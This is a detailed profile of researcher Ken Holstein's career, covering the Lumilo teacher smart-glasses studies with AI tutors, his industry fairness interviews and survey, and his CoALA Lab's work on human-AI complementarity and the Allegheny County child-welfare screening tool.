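# Ken Holstein: his career and research, from AI tutors in classrooms to the CoALA Lab and EPFL

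## Training and doctoral research on teachers and AI tutors, up to 2019

Kenneth (Ken) Holstein researches human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design those systems for them. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh, and interned at Microsoft Research during that time. He then became an assistant professor in the department where he had trained, CMU's Human-Computer Interaction Institute (HCII), and founded the CoALA (Co-Augmentation, Learning, and AI) Lab there. Most recently, EPFL (2026), the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne, announced that its governing board had approved his appointment as a tenure-track assistant professor of computer science and communication systems in March 2026.

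Holstein earned a bachelor's degree in psychology, with a cognitive focus, from the University of Pittsburgh, then a master's degree and a doctorate in human-computer interaction (HCI) from Carnegie Mellon University, according to his CMU profile page, *Ken Holstein*. In *A Conversation about the Learning Sciences and Human-AI Interaction*, a 2023 interview with the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, he recalls undergraduate research in computational cognitive science on how people learn so much about the world from so little information, compared with the best machine learning systems. He had planned a career in basic research like this, but as graduation approached he wanted work with "more immediate potential for positive real-world impact". HCI and the learning sciences let him study human learning and expertise in the places where people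 use them.

Holstein's doctoral work involved education from the start. Siebel Scholars' *Kenneth Holstein*, a page written in his fifth year as a doctoral student, lists a fellowship in CMU's Program in Interdisciplinary Educational Research. His degree is in human-computer interaction, although the page lists it under computer science. His 2019 thesis was titled *Designing real-time teacher augmentation to combine strengths of human and AI instruction*. He wrote the main papers on the project with Vincent Aleven and Bruce McLaren, two colleagues at the Human-Computer Interaction Institute (HCII). Aleven had by then spent more than two decades building tutoring software.

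### AI tutors and the teachers who work beside them

An AI tutor, which researchers usually call an intelligent tutoring system, is software that follows a student's steps on a problem and adapts its hints and exercises. Holstein's studies used Lynnette, a tutor for linear equations. If a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 types 3x = 25 as the next line, Lynnette marks the step red (correct steps turn green), and the student can ask for a hint. Tutors like this also keep a running estimate of what the student knows, often as the probability that the student has mastered each skill, and use it to choose what comes next. Holstein and Aleven (2021), in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, cite several meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) in which such tutors helped students learn more than other forms of instruction did.

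In *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* (2019), Holstein, McLaren and Aleven cite a field study that Schofield and colleagues published in 1994. It suggested that a key benefit of tutoring software in class may be that it frees the teacher to help students one at a time. The students in that study tended to think the teacher gave better individual help than the software, but they still preferred the tutor sessions to ordinary lessons, partly because they got more of the teacher's attention.

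But the same software makes other parts of the teacher's job harder. Each student may be working on a different problem at a different speed, so the teacher can no longer learn much about the class's progress by glancing around the room. The tutor also sets the sequence and pace without the teacher's input, which can conflict with the lesson plan.

Holstein's aim was to turn this loose arrangement into human-AI complementarity, the case in which a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. If we measure performance by errors, the condition is:

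error(team) < min( error(human), error(AI) )

where "min" picks the smaller of the two numbers. Take an invented case in which a teacher and a program each have to judge which of 30 students are stuck. The teacher alone gets 9 students wrong and the program alone gets 6 wrong. If the two together get 4 wrong, they are complementary, because 4 is below 6. If together they get 7 wrong, they are not: the teacher has improved with the program's help, but the program would have done better without the teacher.

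Many real pairings of people and AI fail this test. Holstein and Aleven cite a success in radiology, where doctors and an AI system together diagnosed chest X-rays better than either did alone. They contrast it with a study by Green and Chen, in which adding crowdworkers to a criminal risk assessment made the predictions worse than the model's own. They attribute many such failures to pairing people with AI when there was no reason to expect the two to know different things. A classroom looks more promising because the software has a record of every step each student has taken, while the teacher can see students' faces and knows that a particular child is never lazy.

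### Designing Lumilo with teachers

Lumilo, the smart glasses at the centre of the thesis, runs on Microsoft's HoloLens, a headset that draws images over the wearer's view of the room. The headset came fairly late in the project, which used co-design, meaning that a system is designed together with the people who will use it or be affected by it. The researchers began by asking five middle school mathematics teachers, in separate sessions, which superpowers they would choose for their work.

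Each teacher wrote ideas on index cards and ranked them while explaining the ranking aloud. The teacher then looked through earlier teachers' cards and could add any of them to the ranking. Describing their wishes as superpowers kept the teachers from asking only for what they believed a computer could deliver. All five wanted to see students' thought processes and to know which students were truly stuck and which were almost there and needed a nudge. Four of the five wanted to clone themselves. "Knowing whether students really know something" ranked below most of the other common wishes, although estimates of mastery are among the main things tutoring software reports to teachers.

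Interviews with ten teachers revealed a worry that educational technologists meant to replace them. The teachers also insisted that nothing should draw their eyes away from the class, because they learn so much from students' posture and expressions. Holstein and colleagues then showed five of the teachers eleven storyboards of possible future classrooms to find out what they would reject. They consistently rejected a system that would nudge them to leave one student and go to another, with one objecting, "As an educator, you know when you've got other kids to deal with."

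In an earlier study of four teachers and seven classes using Lynnette, all the teachers reported trying to give most of their time to students they expected to struggle. But the researchers found no significant relationship between the time a student received and that student's score on the test before or after the lessons. A study of seven classes can easily miss a modest relationship. Still, the mismatch between what teachers intended and what the researchers recorded gave the designers a problem worth solving. From the storyboards, they had learned that teachers would accept a display that shows who may need help and leaves the decision to the teacher.

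Trying prototypes changed some of what teachers wanted. In the earliest sessions, a teacher put on plastic glasses frames and looked at a picture of a class while a researcher pressed a button to make labels appear over the students' heads. One label, which four teachers had asked for, flagged frequent careless errors. Every teacher in these sessions was strongly uncomfortable with it because a computer would be judging a child's motivation. Teachers also wanted to see a student's recent mistakes next to the software's diagnosis so that they could second-guess it.

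The team devised a method called Replay Enactments because a picture of a class cannot show whether an alert fires too often or too late over 40 minutes. They played back the recorded keystrokes and clicks of a real class that had used Lynnette, at the original speed, on the screens of an empty computer lab with an invented student's name at each seat. The teacher walked around wearing the prototype and spoke to the absent students as if they were there. Halfway through, one teacher admitted half expecting an icon to change in response to what they were about to tell the students.

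Because the data and the algorithms were real, teachers could catch the software's mistakes. When they looked at a replayed student's screen and disagreed with an alert, they explained why, and the researchers could adjust the detector, sometimes during the session. After several versions, the "struggling" alert combined a student's recent error rate with signs that the student was avoiding hints or was still stuck after using them properly. The icon glowed brighter the longer the trouble lasted. By the last two of the first five sessions, teachers seldom disagreed with what they saw.

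Replayed students cannot react to the teacher and their test scores are already fixed, so the researchers can also use replay to check whether a teacher is drawn to the students who went on to learn least. In six more sessions, with no further changes to the design, the glasses logged how long each teacher stood within four feet of each seat. Teachers spent significantly more time with replayed students who had scored low beforehand, and with those who had gone on to learn little. Holstein and colleagues rightly call this finding preliminary, because the comparison was with those seven earlier classes, which had other teachers and live students.

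Holstein and his colleagues next took the glasses into schools, using a second method, Causal Alignment Analysis, to guide the revisions. The designer starts with a desired outcome and works backwards to the change in student behaviour that would produce it, the change in teacher behaviour that would produce that, and what the tool could do to bring about the teacher's change. With Lumilo, for example, an icon over a stuck student might bring the teacher over sooner, which might help the student get unstuck and score better on a test. The designer then tests each link in this causal chain against classroom data, and may have to revise the chain as well as the tool.

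Holstein and Aleven report four pilot studies run this way, with 14 teachers, 15 classrooms (18 in the 2019 article) and 304 students. The researchers tracked how teachers divided their time, and they changed the design between rounds. By the end, classroom observation and a causal model of how students learn with tutors both suggested that Lumilo was directing teachers' attention to where students most needed it.

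The finished prototype was a headset that showed teachers symbols floating over students who met certain conditions. The Hechinger Report's *These glasses give teachers superpowers* describes its use by Robert Mawhinney, a teacher at a junior high school near Pittsburgh. He saw smiley faces over students who were on track, question marks over those who were stuck, exclamation points over those who might be abusing the hints, and "Zzz" over those who had apparently given up. He could tap the air to open a student's screen, and a display on the wall showed the share of the class that had mastered each skill. Mawhinney could correct a dropped minus sign from across the room, but he found the headset too heavy to wear for long.

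In one pilot class, an alert suggested that a student was abusing hints. The teacher thought this out of character, went over to ask, and found that the student was colour-blind and could not tell Lynnette's red from its green. The software had detected a real pattern that the teacher might never have noticed, but it could not find the cause. Most visits to students were less eventful. The average visit lasted about 24 seconds, and often the teacher taught no mathematics, only asking what the student should do next or offering encouragement.

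### The classroom experiment

In an experiment published in 2018, Holstein, McLaren and Aleven tested whether the glasses helped students learn. It involved 343 middle school students in 18 classrooms, taught by eight teachers. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, and did this separately for each teacher's classes so that differences between teachers would not be mistaken for effects of the glasses.

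In the first condition the teacher walked around as usual, without glasses. In the second the teacher wore a reduced version of Lumilo, which could show any student's screen from a distance but gave no alerts or analysis. In the third the teacher had the full version. Students in all three conditions took a 15-minute test on solving linear equations, worked with Lynnette for two class sessions, and then took another 15-minute test. Fifty-seven students missed at least one day, which left 286 for the analysis.

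Students learned more when their teacher wore the full version of the glasses than when the teacher wore none. This was a demanding comparison because the students whose teachers had no glasses also used an AI tutor that earlier studies had found effective. Students whose teachers wore the full version also learned more than those whose teachers wore the reduced version, so the analytics accounted for part of the gain.

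More than half of the gain appeared with the reduced glasses, according to a later article in The Hechinger Report, which leaves less than half attributable to the analytics. Some of the gain with the reduced glasses may reflect how teachers used the remote view, but students also worked more diligently and gamed the tutor less when they saw the teacher wearing the device. The 2018 paper, as quoted in Tes' *‘Smart’ glasses for teachers help pupils learn*, suggests "a motivational effect" from students' awareness that a teacher is monitoring them. Holstein told The Hechinger Report that he had included the condition as a sanity test, to avoid giving the analytics too much credit. He expected the effect to fade as the novelty wore off, and he advised schools against taking it as a reason to watch students more closely.

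The full version of Lumilo mainly helped students who started behind. In the other two conditions, students with higher scores on the first test tended to benefit more from the tutor, a common pattern in such classrooms. With full Lumilo, students with low initial scores improved more than similar students in the other conditions, while students with high scores did about as well as they would have otherwise, so the gap narrowed. Teachers with the analytics also spent much more of their time with the low scorers. This extra attention probably caused some of the extra learning, but the evidence for that is correlational because the researchers randomised who got the glasses, not how much attention students received. Later work on tutoring fits the pattern. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, from 2026, cites an evaluation by Gurung and colleagues in which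 human-AI tutoring helped lower-performing students more than higher-performing ones.

The lessons lasted only two class sessions and the second test followed directly, so it is not known whether students kept what they had gained, or whether teachers would still act on the icons after six months with the glasses. Linear equations suit an AI tutor unusually well because software can check every step, and the results may not apply to subjects such as essay writing. All eight teachers had at least five years' experience of middle school mathematics and had used AI tutors before; a novice might find the icons a burden. With only 18 classes across three conditions, a few unusual classes could also shift the size of the effect.

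The experiment also did not test complementarity in the strict sense of the inequality above, because every class had both a teacher and a tutor. The result supports the narrower claim that a teacher and a tutor do better when the teacher can see what the tutor has recorded. This is still useful for schools that already own such software.

Holstein had planned a large national study for April 2020, but the pandemic closed the schools before it could begin. The research has continued under Aleven. *Teacher noticing and student learning in human-AI partnered classrooms* analysed ten classrooms that used a mixed-reality teacher tool. It compared where teachers looked, whom they visited and when they opened the detailed screens, and found that opening those screens was most strongly associated with learning gains. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics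 Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes a grant of almost $2 million for a successor, Lumilo 2, with about 60 classrooms and two randomised experiments planned by mid-2027. One will compare live analytics with analytics that stop at the previous day. The other will add recommendations about whom to help and how. Teachers had rejected a similar idea at the storyboard stage, but some of those who later tried the working prototype had begun to ask for it.

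## The Microsoft Research internship and the study of fairness in industry

During his doctorate, Holstein interned at Microsoft Research for a summer, almost certainly in 2018. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan et al., 2019) says the work began during a summer internship but doesn't give the year. However, it cites web pages accessed between June and September 2018, and it was published in May 2019.

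Three of his co-authors, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Miroslav Dudík and Hanna Wallach, worked at Microsoft Research in New York. The fourth, Hal Daumé III, worked at both Microsoft Research and the University of Maryland. Dudík and Wallach had just helped to develop a method for making models fairer. They set out with Holstein to learn whether such methods met companies' needs.

### What fairness research offered in 2018

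Machine learning researchers who worked on fairness mostly produced statistical definitions of it, and methods for correcting a model that violated one. A typical definition requires a model to make mistakes at the same rate for each group. For a program that screens job applicants, it could read:

P(rejected | qualified woman) = P(rejected | qualified man)

Suppose the program rejects 20% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men. It does not meet the definition, and a developer could correct it by lowering the score women need until the rates match.

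This correction works only if someone has thought to check for sex, and the developer knows each applicant's sex and has some way of telling who was really qualified. Most of these methods also treated the training data, the examples from which a model learns, as fixed. If the program does badly with women because its training data includes few of them, the developer might do better to collect more examples.

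In *Fairness in Machine Learning with Hanna Wallach*, a TWIML AI podcast interview from about this time, Wallach traces unfairness to people's decisions at every stage of building a system. She thought that talk of unfair algorithms missed much of this problem. Developers of predictive policing software, for example, may use arrests to measure crime, although police have watched some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Yet Holstein and his co-authors knew of only one earlier study that had asked practitioners what they needed to make their systems fairer, and those practitioners worked in the public sector.

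### Interviews, an oracle and a branching survey

The researchers began with half-hour calls to six product managers, then interviewed 29 more people for 40 to 60 minutes each. The 35 interviewees came from 25 product teams at 10 companies and worked on products such as web search, chatbots, image captioning and tutoring software. Recruiting them was difficult because some contacts feared that their company would be named in the press, and some distrusted researchers who had built their reputations by criticising products from outside.

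In the longer interviews, the researchers asked about real episodes from each stage of product development. They asked the interviewee to imagine returning to those moments with a magical oracle that could answer any question. Like the superpowers in Holstein's sessions with teachers, the oracle was meant to keep people from asking only for what seemed possible. The interviewer then asked how the team currently tried to answer each question. A manager of a translation product wanted an oracle that could supply a hundred more examples of a fault, because colleagues would then be easier to persuade that it was serious.

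The researchers based an anonymous survey on the themes of the interviews and analysed the answers of 267 practitioners. Respondents saw only the sections that applied to them. For example, someone whose team had never detected a fairness problem skipped the questions about fixing one. Each percentage therefore needs to be reported with the group it refers to. The head counts in this table are approximations calculated from the published percentages.

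| Answer | Share | Group it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Team considers fairness when collecting or selecting data | 58% | Those whose teams had some control over data (65% of respondents, about 174 people) |
| Team has found a possible fairness problem | 49% | Those who saw the question (63%, about 168) |
| Suspects that there are undetected problems | 80% | Those whose teams had found none (about 86) |
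| Team collected more training data to fix a problem | 73% | Those whose teams had tried to fix one (21%, about 56) |
| Team has fairness metrics | 23% | Those who saw the question (26%, about 69) |
| Would find it very or extremely useful to have tools for checking fairness without individual demographic data | 70% | Those who saw the question (69%, about 184) |
| Team gives fairness high priority | 21% | Survey respondents as a whole |

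### What the teams struggled with

Teams that tried to fix a problem usually turned first to the data, which most of the research treated as fixed. The 73% in the table is only about 41 people, but the interviews support the finding. An engineer working on automated essay scoring said the model needed examples of high-scoring essays by African American students, and the team's data contained very few. Finding more meant paying people to score many more essays, so the engineer wanted to know which schools to collect from. Teams also had little idea how much extra data they needed. One developer said it could take two weeks to find out whether a guess was right.

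Collecting more data is also hard for a team that cannot recognise what is missing. Customers complained that an image captioning product identified celebrities from some countries well but routinely misidentified major stars from others. A developer on the team reported being able to recognise Beyoncé, but not the Taiwanese celebrities whose pictures the team would have to add.

Many teams learned of problems only after release, from customers or bad press. About half of respondents (51%) said this described their team very or extremely accurately, despite its efforts to test products on users. One engineer said you had to put the model out and see whether "someone raises hell online".

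To look for problems earlier, a team usually needs to know which users belong to which group. Many teams did not have this information. Companies that sell to American schools, for instance, are typically not allowed to collect it for individual students. Figures for a whole school are a poor substitute, because only the gifted students may be using the product. A team working on automated hiring built a program to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided against using it. Such a tool can have biases of its own, so it would also need to be checked.

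Sometimes the best available fix changed neither the data nor the model. One captioning system often labelled female doctors as nurses, and its developers traced the fault to an imbalance in the training data. They solved it by replacing both labels with "healthcare professional", which removed the stereotype but made the captions vaguer. In another case, a web search team tried to change the results for "CEO", which were mostly pictures of white men, but many users in its studies objected to the company "manipulating" what they saw.

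Most interviewees said their employers did not generally reward work on fairness, and many did it in their own time. In the survey, 36% of respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all, and 21% said their team prioritised it "a lot" or "a great deal".

Holstein, Wallach and their co-authors soon took these results to practitioners in *Challenges of incorporating algorithmic 'fairness' into practice*, a 90-minute tutorial in 2019 with three co-organisers from Spotify. Wortman Vaughan covered what can go wrong at each stage of development, and Holstein had 20 minutes to present the interviews and survey. The tutorial's advice included being willing to abandon a project, an option that methods for correcting a model leave out.

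### How far the results reach

The sample probably leans towards people who care about fairness, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts, asked them to pass the invitation on, and deliberately approached teams whose products had received bad press. They acknowledge this and suggest reading many of the results as obstacles that even motivated people meet. If the sample does lean this way, the share who reported a high priority, 21%, may well be too high for the industry as a whole. The answers about useful tools deserve less weight than the accounts of actual episodes, because it is easy to say that a tool that does not exist would be useful.

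The study also describes the industry as it was in 2018. Many developers now build on large language models trained by another company, so they cannot simply add examples to the training data when they find a fault. Holstein's three later studies of practitioners did not repeat the survey, so there are no newer figures from them for how many teams collect more data, lack demographic records or discover problems after release. The later studies show more of how people do the work, and in two of them the researchers watched practitioners instead of relying only on their accounts.

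### Watching developers use fairness toolkits

By 2022, companies had packaged many of the definitions and corrections into free software. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners try two of these toolkits for the first time: IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft Research. All had encountered fairness problems in their jobs. Each used data on about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools to build a model to help decide which students needed extra tutoring, then thought aloud while checking the model for unfairness.

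Nine of the 11 considered sex a sensitive feature, and seven of these tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. This often fails because other columns in the data can act as proxies for the missing one, but none of the seven considered this. Five of the seven people who had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. Most copied code directly from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to think through the possible implications of the choice of metric or sensitive feature.

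An hour-long session with unfamiliar software encourages shortcuts, but 14 of the 24 people who answered a survey question said they would look for the fastest available solution at work too. Only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness. The sample was small and again self-selected, but the answers are consistent with the 2018 findings. The toolkits had made the methods easier to obtain, but developers still had little help deciding which one suited their product.

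### Getting colleagues to cooperate

The 2018 interviewees had often struggled to persuade their colleagues that a problem was real. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) looked at how people in different jobs work together on fairness. The study consisted of 17 interviews and five workshops, involving 23 practitioners from 17 companies.

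Much of these people's work was "bridging", or helping colleagues in other roles understand one another. Engineers tended to judge a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers thought more about how it affected customers. One product manager turned regular team meetings into sessions where both sides examined the model's errors. A machine learning engineer wrote an introduction to fairness in their spare time, and the company later made it standard reading for new staff.

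Others used "piggybacking", attaching fairness work to something the company already valued. After a data scientist repeatedly failed to get a fairness checklist adopted, their group added its fairness questions to a privacy questionnaire that the company already required every product team to complete before launch. A product manager scored models from 1 to 10 and marked down those with no fairness analysis, because engineers "just don't like low scores".

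Participants worried about the drawbacks of these tactics. A score is easy to communicate but can hide the harm it is supposed to represent, and the data scientist doubted that borrowing the privacy team's process could last. Everyone who described using privacy procedures worked for a company with at least 25,000 employees, so smaller firms may have nothing comparable to borrow. Most participants' employers left fairness out of annual staff evaluations. This seems to have changed little since 2018, at least for people who had already chosen to work on fairness.

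### Reaching developers who are not interested

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the people whom earlier research had mostly missed. RAI, or responsible AI, is the usual industry name for work on fairness and other possible harms. By then, many companies had given staff formal responsibility for this work and some had made reviews compulsory, so the 2018 description of volunteers working without support no longer fitted every company.

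The researchers spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation. Its governance team offered templates, training and personal coaching, but the data scientists largely ignored them. One team filled in the templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible concerns, a data scientist immediately replied that the project had none. The study covered only one organisation, but it shows that a company can provide much of the support that was missing in 2018 and still get very little engagement.

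Nahar and colleagues suspected that familiar news stories about race and gender had led developers to assume the subject did not concern them. They built a system that uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write "sticky stories" about harm that a developer's own product could cause. The system combines different kinds of harm with different groups of people, including groups the developer might overlook. It then discards predictable stories, adds concrete detail and selects the two with the most severe harm. In one example, maintenance software delays repairs to an accessible lift because it gets little use, and the disabled employee who depends on the lift is trapped inside for hours.

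To test the stories, the researchers recruited 29 practitioners through advertisements about evaluating machine learning in general, and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. Each participant completed two parts of a Microsoft assessment form for one of their own projects, the first without stories. For the second, some read sticky stories and others read plain ones of similar length, which GPT-4o had written from a single prompt.

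People who read the sticky stories spent an average of 16.6 minutes on the second part, up from 5.4 on the first, while those who read the plain stories went from 7.5 minutes to 8.3. The sticky stories also led people to name more new kinds of harm, an average of 1.4 compared with 0.3. One participant, who worked on code generation, said at first that they did not really believe in responsible AI and listed no harms. They found the stories implausible, but then conceded that a model could work less well on code written by people who do not use English.

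Participants may have spent some of the extra time reading, since they could ask for more stories and one spent 31 minutes on five. The stories were also meant to be dramatic, which may lead developers to worry about a vivid but unlikely harm and neglect a duller, more common one. Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as stricter data checks or recruiting more varied people for data collection, while the three who had read plain stories reported little action. The researchers received few replies and did not inspect the products, so it is unknown whether any became fairer.

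## The CoALA Lab at Carnegie Mellon: people, studies and paper awards

Holstein completed his doctorate in 2019, according to his CMU profile, and then joined the HCII's faculty as an assistant professor. The CMU CoALA Lab's *Overview of Current Research* (2021) presents his research group's projects on child welfare, design and fairness. Two postdoctoral researchers left the group that year, so it had probably started by 2020.

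A biography on the Federation of American Scientists' website expands the lab's name differently, as Co-Augmentation, Co-Learning, and Collaborative AI. In his interview with the Institute of Education Sciences, Holstein said that co-augmentation means designing AI systems that support workers' strengths and also draw on them. He used co-learning to mean that a system learns from what workers know and helps them get better at their jobs. He thought that research on complementarity had neglected learning, because it mostly treated a person's ability as fixed. For example, a one-afternoon experiment cannot show what a doctor would learn about a program's mistakes over a year.

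The group concentrates on care-based, creative and social work. The University of Pittsburgh's *Ken Holstein, PhD* says forecasters expect these kinds of work to resist full automation. If people keep doing these jobs, it matters whether AI helps or hinders them. In *Emerging Trends in HCI with Ken Holstein*, an interview from his time at CMU, Holstein says he sees "more failure modes than success modes" in the workplaces he studies. Some organisations try to automate things that people do much better, and others introduce software that makes it harder for people to do what they do best. He likes to study these systems while only a few hospitals or public agencies are trying them, because the software becomes difficult to change once organisations build policies around it.

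### Collaborators and students

Holstein's closest collaborator on AI in public services was Haiyi Zhu, and they jointly supervised the doctoral student Anna Kawakami. The three worked with Steven Wu and Adam Perer on the child-welfare studies described below. Hoda Heidari worked with Holstein on the theory of complementarity. Nikolas Martelaro and Lining Yao joined him and the doctoral student Frederic Gmeiner in studying how designers learn to create things with AI. Motahhare Eslami worked on the lab's projects on fairness and on involving affected people in the design of AI.

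Holstein's EPFL page lists six doctoral alumni and their next jobs:

| Doctoral graduate | Year | Next job |
|---|---|---|
| Charvi Rastogi | 2023 | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Wesley Hanwen Deng | 2026 | Senior researcher, Microsoft Research |
| Alicia DeVrio | 2026 | Assistant professor, Georgia Tech |
| Luke Guerdan | 2026 | Research engineer, Duolingo |
| Frederic Gmeiner | 2026 | Senior applied scientist, Microsoft |
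| Anna Kawakami | 2026 | AI research scientist, Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST |

Among the lab's former postdocs, Devansh Saxena is now an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, LuEttaMae Lawrence is an assistant professor at Utah State University, and Alex Ahmed is a developer at Sassafras Tech Collective.

### Where complementary strengths come from

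Lumilo relied on a fairly obvious difference between the AI tutor, which records every step, and the teacher, who can see the class. Rastogi, Leqi, Holstein and Heidari (2022) set out to list such differences more generally in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*. A designer could use such a list to check, before building anything, whether a person and a machine learning (ML) model would complement each other.

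A person and a model may be working on different tasks. A lending model estimates the risk of default, while a banker may also want to keep a good relationship with the client. A model also needs a recorded outcome to predict, and this can be a poor substitute for what people care about. Rastogi and colleagues cite a study of a hospital tool that used the cost of patients' care to measure how much care they needed. This contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones.

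People and models may also have different information. A doctor can see how ill a patient looks, while a model may have learned from more cases than any doctor will see. They also reason differently. People look for causes and can learn from one or two examples, which helps in unfamiliar situations but sometimes leads them to mistake a coincidence for a cause. Models are better at finding reliable patterns in large amounts of data. People and models can also do different things with their conclusions. A tutoring program can give an instant hint, but a teacher can also comfort the student or go back to an earlier topic. People are often less consistent than a standard model, which gives the same answer whenever it receives the same case.

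To study how the two might share the work, Rastogi and colleagues treat the joint decision as a weighted average:

joint decision = w × person's decision + (1 − w) × model's decision

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and can change from case to case. If a teacher predicts a test score of 60, a program predicts 80 and w is 0.25, the joint prediction is 75. Two further formulas describe the pattern of sharing:

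across-case sharing = variance of w over all cases

within-case sharing = 1 − average of (w − (1 − w))²

Suppose there are four cases. If the person decides two of them alone and the model decides the other two, across-case sharing is 0.25 and within-case sharing is 0. If the weight w is 0.3 in all four, across-case sharing is 0 because the weight never changes. Within-case sharing is then 1 − (0.3 − 0.7)², or 0.84. A hospital might use the first arrangement by sending easy scans to a program and hard ones to a radiologist, or the second by having both contribute to every scan. Neither number measures whether the pair performs better than its members, so the researchers have to check that separately.

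They tested this with a simulated person and a simulated model, each predicting a number from up to ten pieces of information. When the two had no information in common, blending their predictions in each case tended to work best. When they shared eight pieces and each had one of its own, choosing the better prediction was more often the best approach. The combined prediction had a smaller error than either alone.

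This is a best case, because the researchers calculated the ideal weights using test cases whose outcomes they already had. A real team has to decide whom to trust before it learns the outcome. A weighted average also has to fall between the two original answers, so the formula leaves out a person who responds to a puzzling prediction by looking for more information. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the lab's researchers met workers whose job was largely to gather such information.

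### The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in August 2016. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener gathers information, runs the tool and recommends whether to "screen in" the family, meaning to investigate it. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation for some reports of abuse, so the tool matters only where staff have a choice.

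*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that the county used until November 2018. Its two models drew on county records of earlier child-welfare cases, crime, behavioural health treatment and public benefits. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. These are proxy labels, recorded outcomes that a model learns to predict in place of the outcome people care about, which here is harm to the child. The labels can easily differ from actual harm, for example when an angry ex-partner files a second report about a child who is safe.

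Each model scored each child from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score in the family. If one child scored 1 and 15 on the two models and a sibling scored 10 and 3, staff saw 15, which counted as high risk. A score of 18 or more from the foster-care model triggered a "mandatory" screen-in. Supervisors could override it if they documented their reasons, and they screened out 21% of the children in this group.

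Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS, 2024) gives three main aims for the tool: to miss fewer children at risk, to carry out fewer intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely, and to have screeners use data more consistently. It also says that screeners always have discretion over how they use the score.

### How the workers used the score

The same ten researchers published two papers about the hotline in 2022. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) is based on about 37.5 hours of observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, over two visits in July 2021. The researchers listened to 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation that used the tool, and watched supervisors make 14 decisions. Much of the evidence therefore comes from cases that workers remembered, which may be more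 striking than usual.

Workers mostly decided whether to trust a score by thinking about what could have caused it. Repeated reports raise a family's score, but screeners sometimes concluded from their phone calls that separated parents were reporting each other in a dispute. In one case, staff overrode a high score because it seemed to come mainly from records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They also corrected low scores, in one case choosing to investigate because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative who was not included in the tool's calculation.

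The county had tried to give the tool some of this context. In 2018 it added the type of allegation to the calculation at the workers' request, but screeners could only choose from broad categories such as "Parent/Child Conflict". One screener wanted to remove a piece of information and see the score without it.

Some did roughly that by running the tool with and without a particular family member and comparing the scores. Screeners also used to bet informally on what a score would be. After years of using the tool, most knew very little about how it worked, so they had to teach themselves. The county had published detailed documentation online but deliberately told workers little, in case they adjusted their entries to get the score they wanted. The guessing games made screeners fairly good at predicting scores, but they still saw some they could not explain.

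It is hard to call this co-learning, because workers learned about the tool by trial and error and could put very little of what they knew about a family into it. Kawakami and colleagues also found that organisational pressure affected how much workers relied on the score, regardless of whether they trusted it, so a worker whose decision matched the score may not have found it convincing.

### Racial disparities with and without the workers

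Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened between 2016 and 2018 if the county had followed the tool alone. They assumed it would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else, then compared the results with the workers' actual decisions. The county has never used the tool this way, but critics worried that it or another agency might do so to save money.

The first version of the analysis had problems with its data. On 19 April 2022, county employees told the researchers that they used a different dataset and different rules for excluding cases. Among other things, the identification numbers in the researchers' data contained errors. The county sent new files on 27 April, and two days later the team released Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, which repeated all the calculations.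 This table gives the revised figures, with the original ones in brackets:

| Who decides | Screen-in rate, Black children | Screen-in rate, white children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% (52.5%) | 42.7% (41.2%) | 7.8 (11.3) |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% (61.8%) | 43.1% (52.8%) | 7.1 (9.0) |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% (71.0%) | 50.0% (51.0%) | 17.9 (20.0) |

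The revised data still supported the main result that the gap would have been more than twice as large if the county had followed the tool automatically. But the original paper's title can mislead readers about what the workers did. They reduced the disparity only relative to that hypothetical set of decisions. In the revised data, the gap hardly changed from what it was in their own decisions before the tool arrived.

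The revision also weakened one reason for using 15 as the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues had chosen it partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers actually made. In the revised data, the tool alone would have screened in about 59% of Black and white children combined, while the workers screened in about 47%. This difference in volume could explain some of the difference between the tool's racial gap and the workers', but probably not all of it, because the workers' relative gap was smaller too. The tool would have screened in Black children at a rate 36% higher than white children, compared with 16% higher for the workers. In the original analysis, the workers' gap was also smaller than the tool's at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

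A software fault makes it harder to say how much of this came from workers overriding the score. Until December 2017 the tool sometimes displayed wrong scores, but the researchers used corrected ones, so in some apparent overrides the worker may have agreed with the score on the screen.

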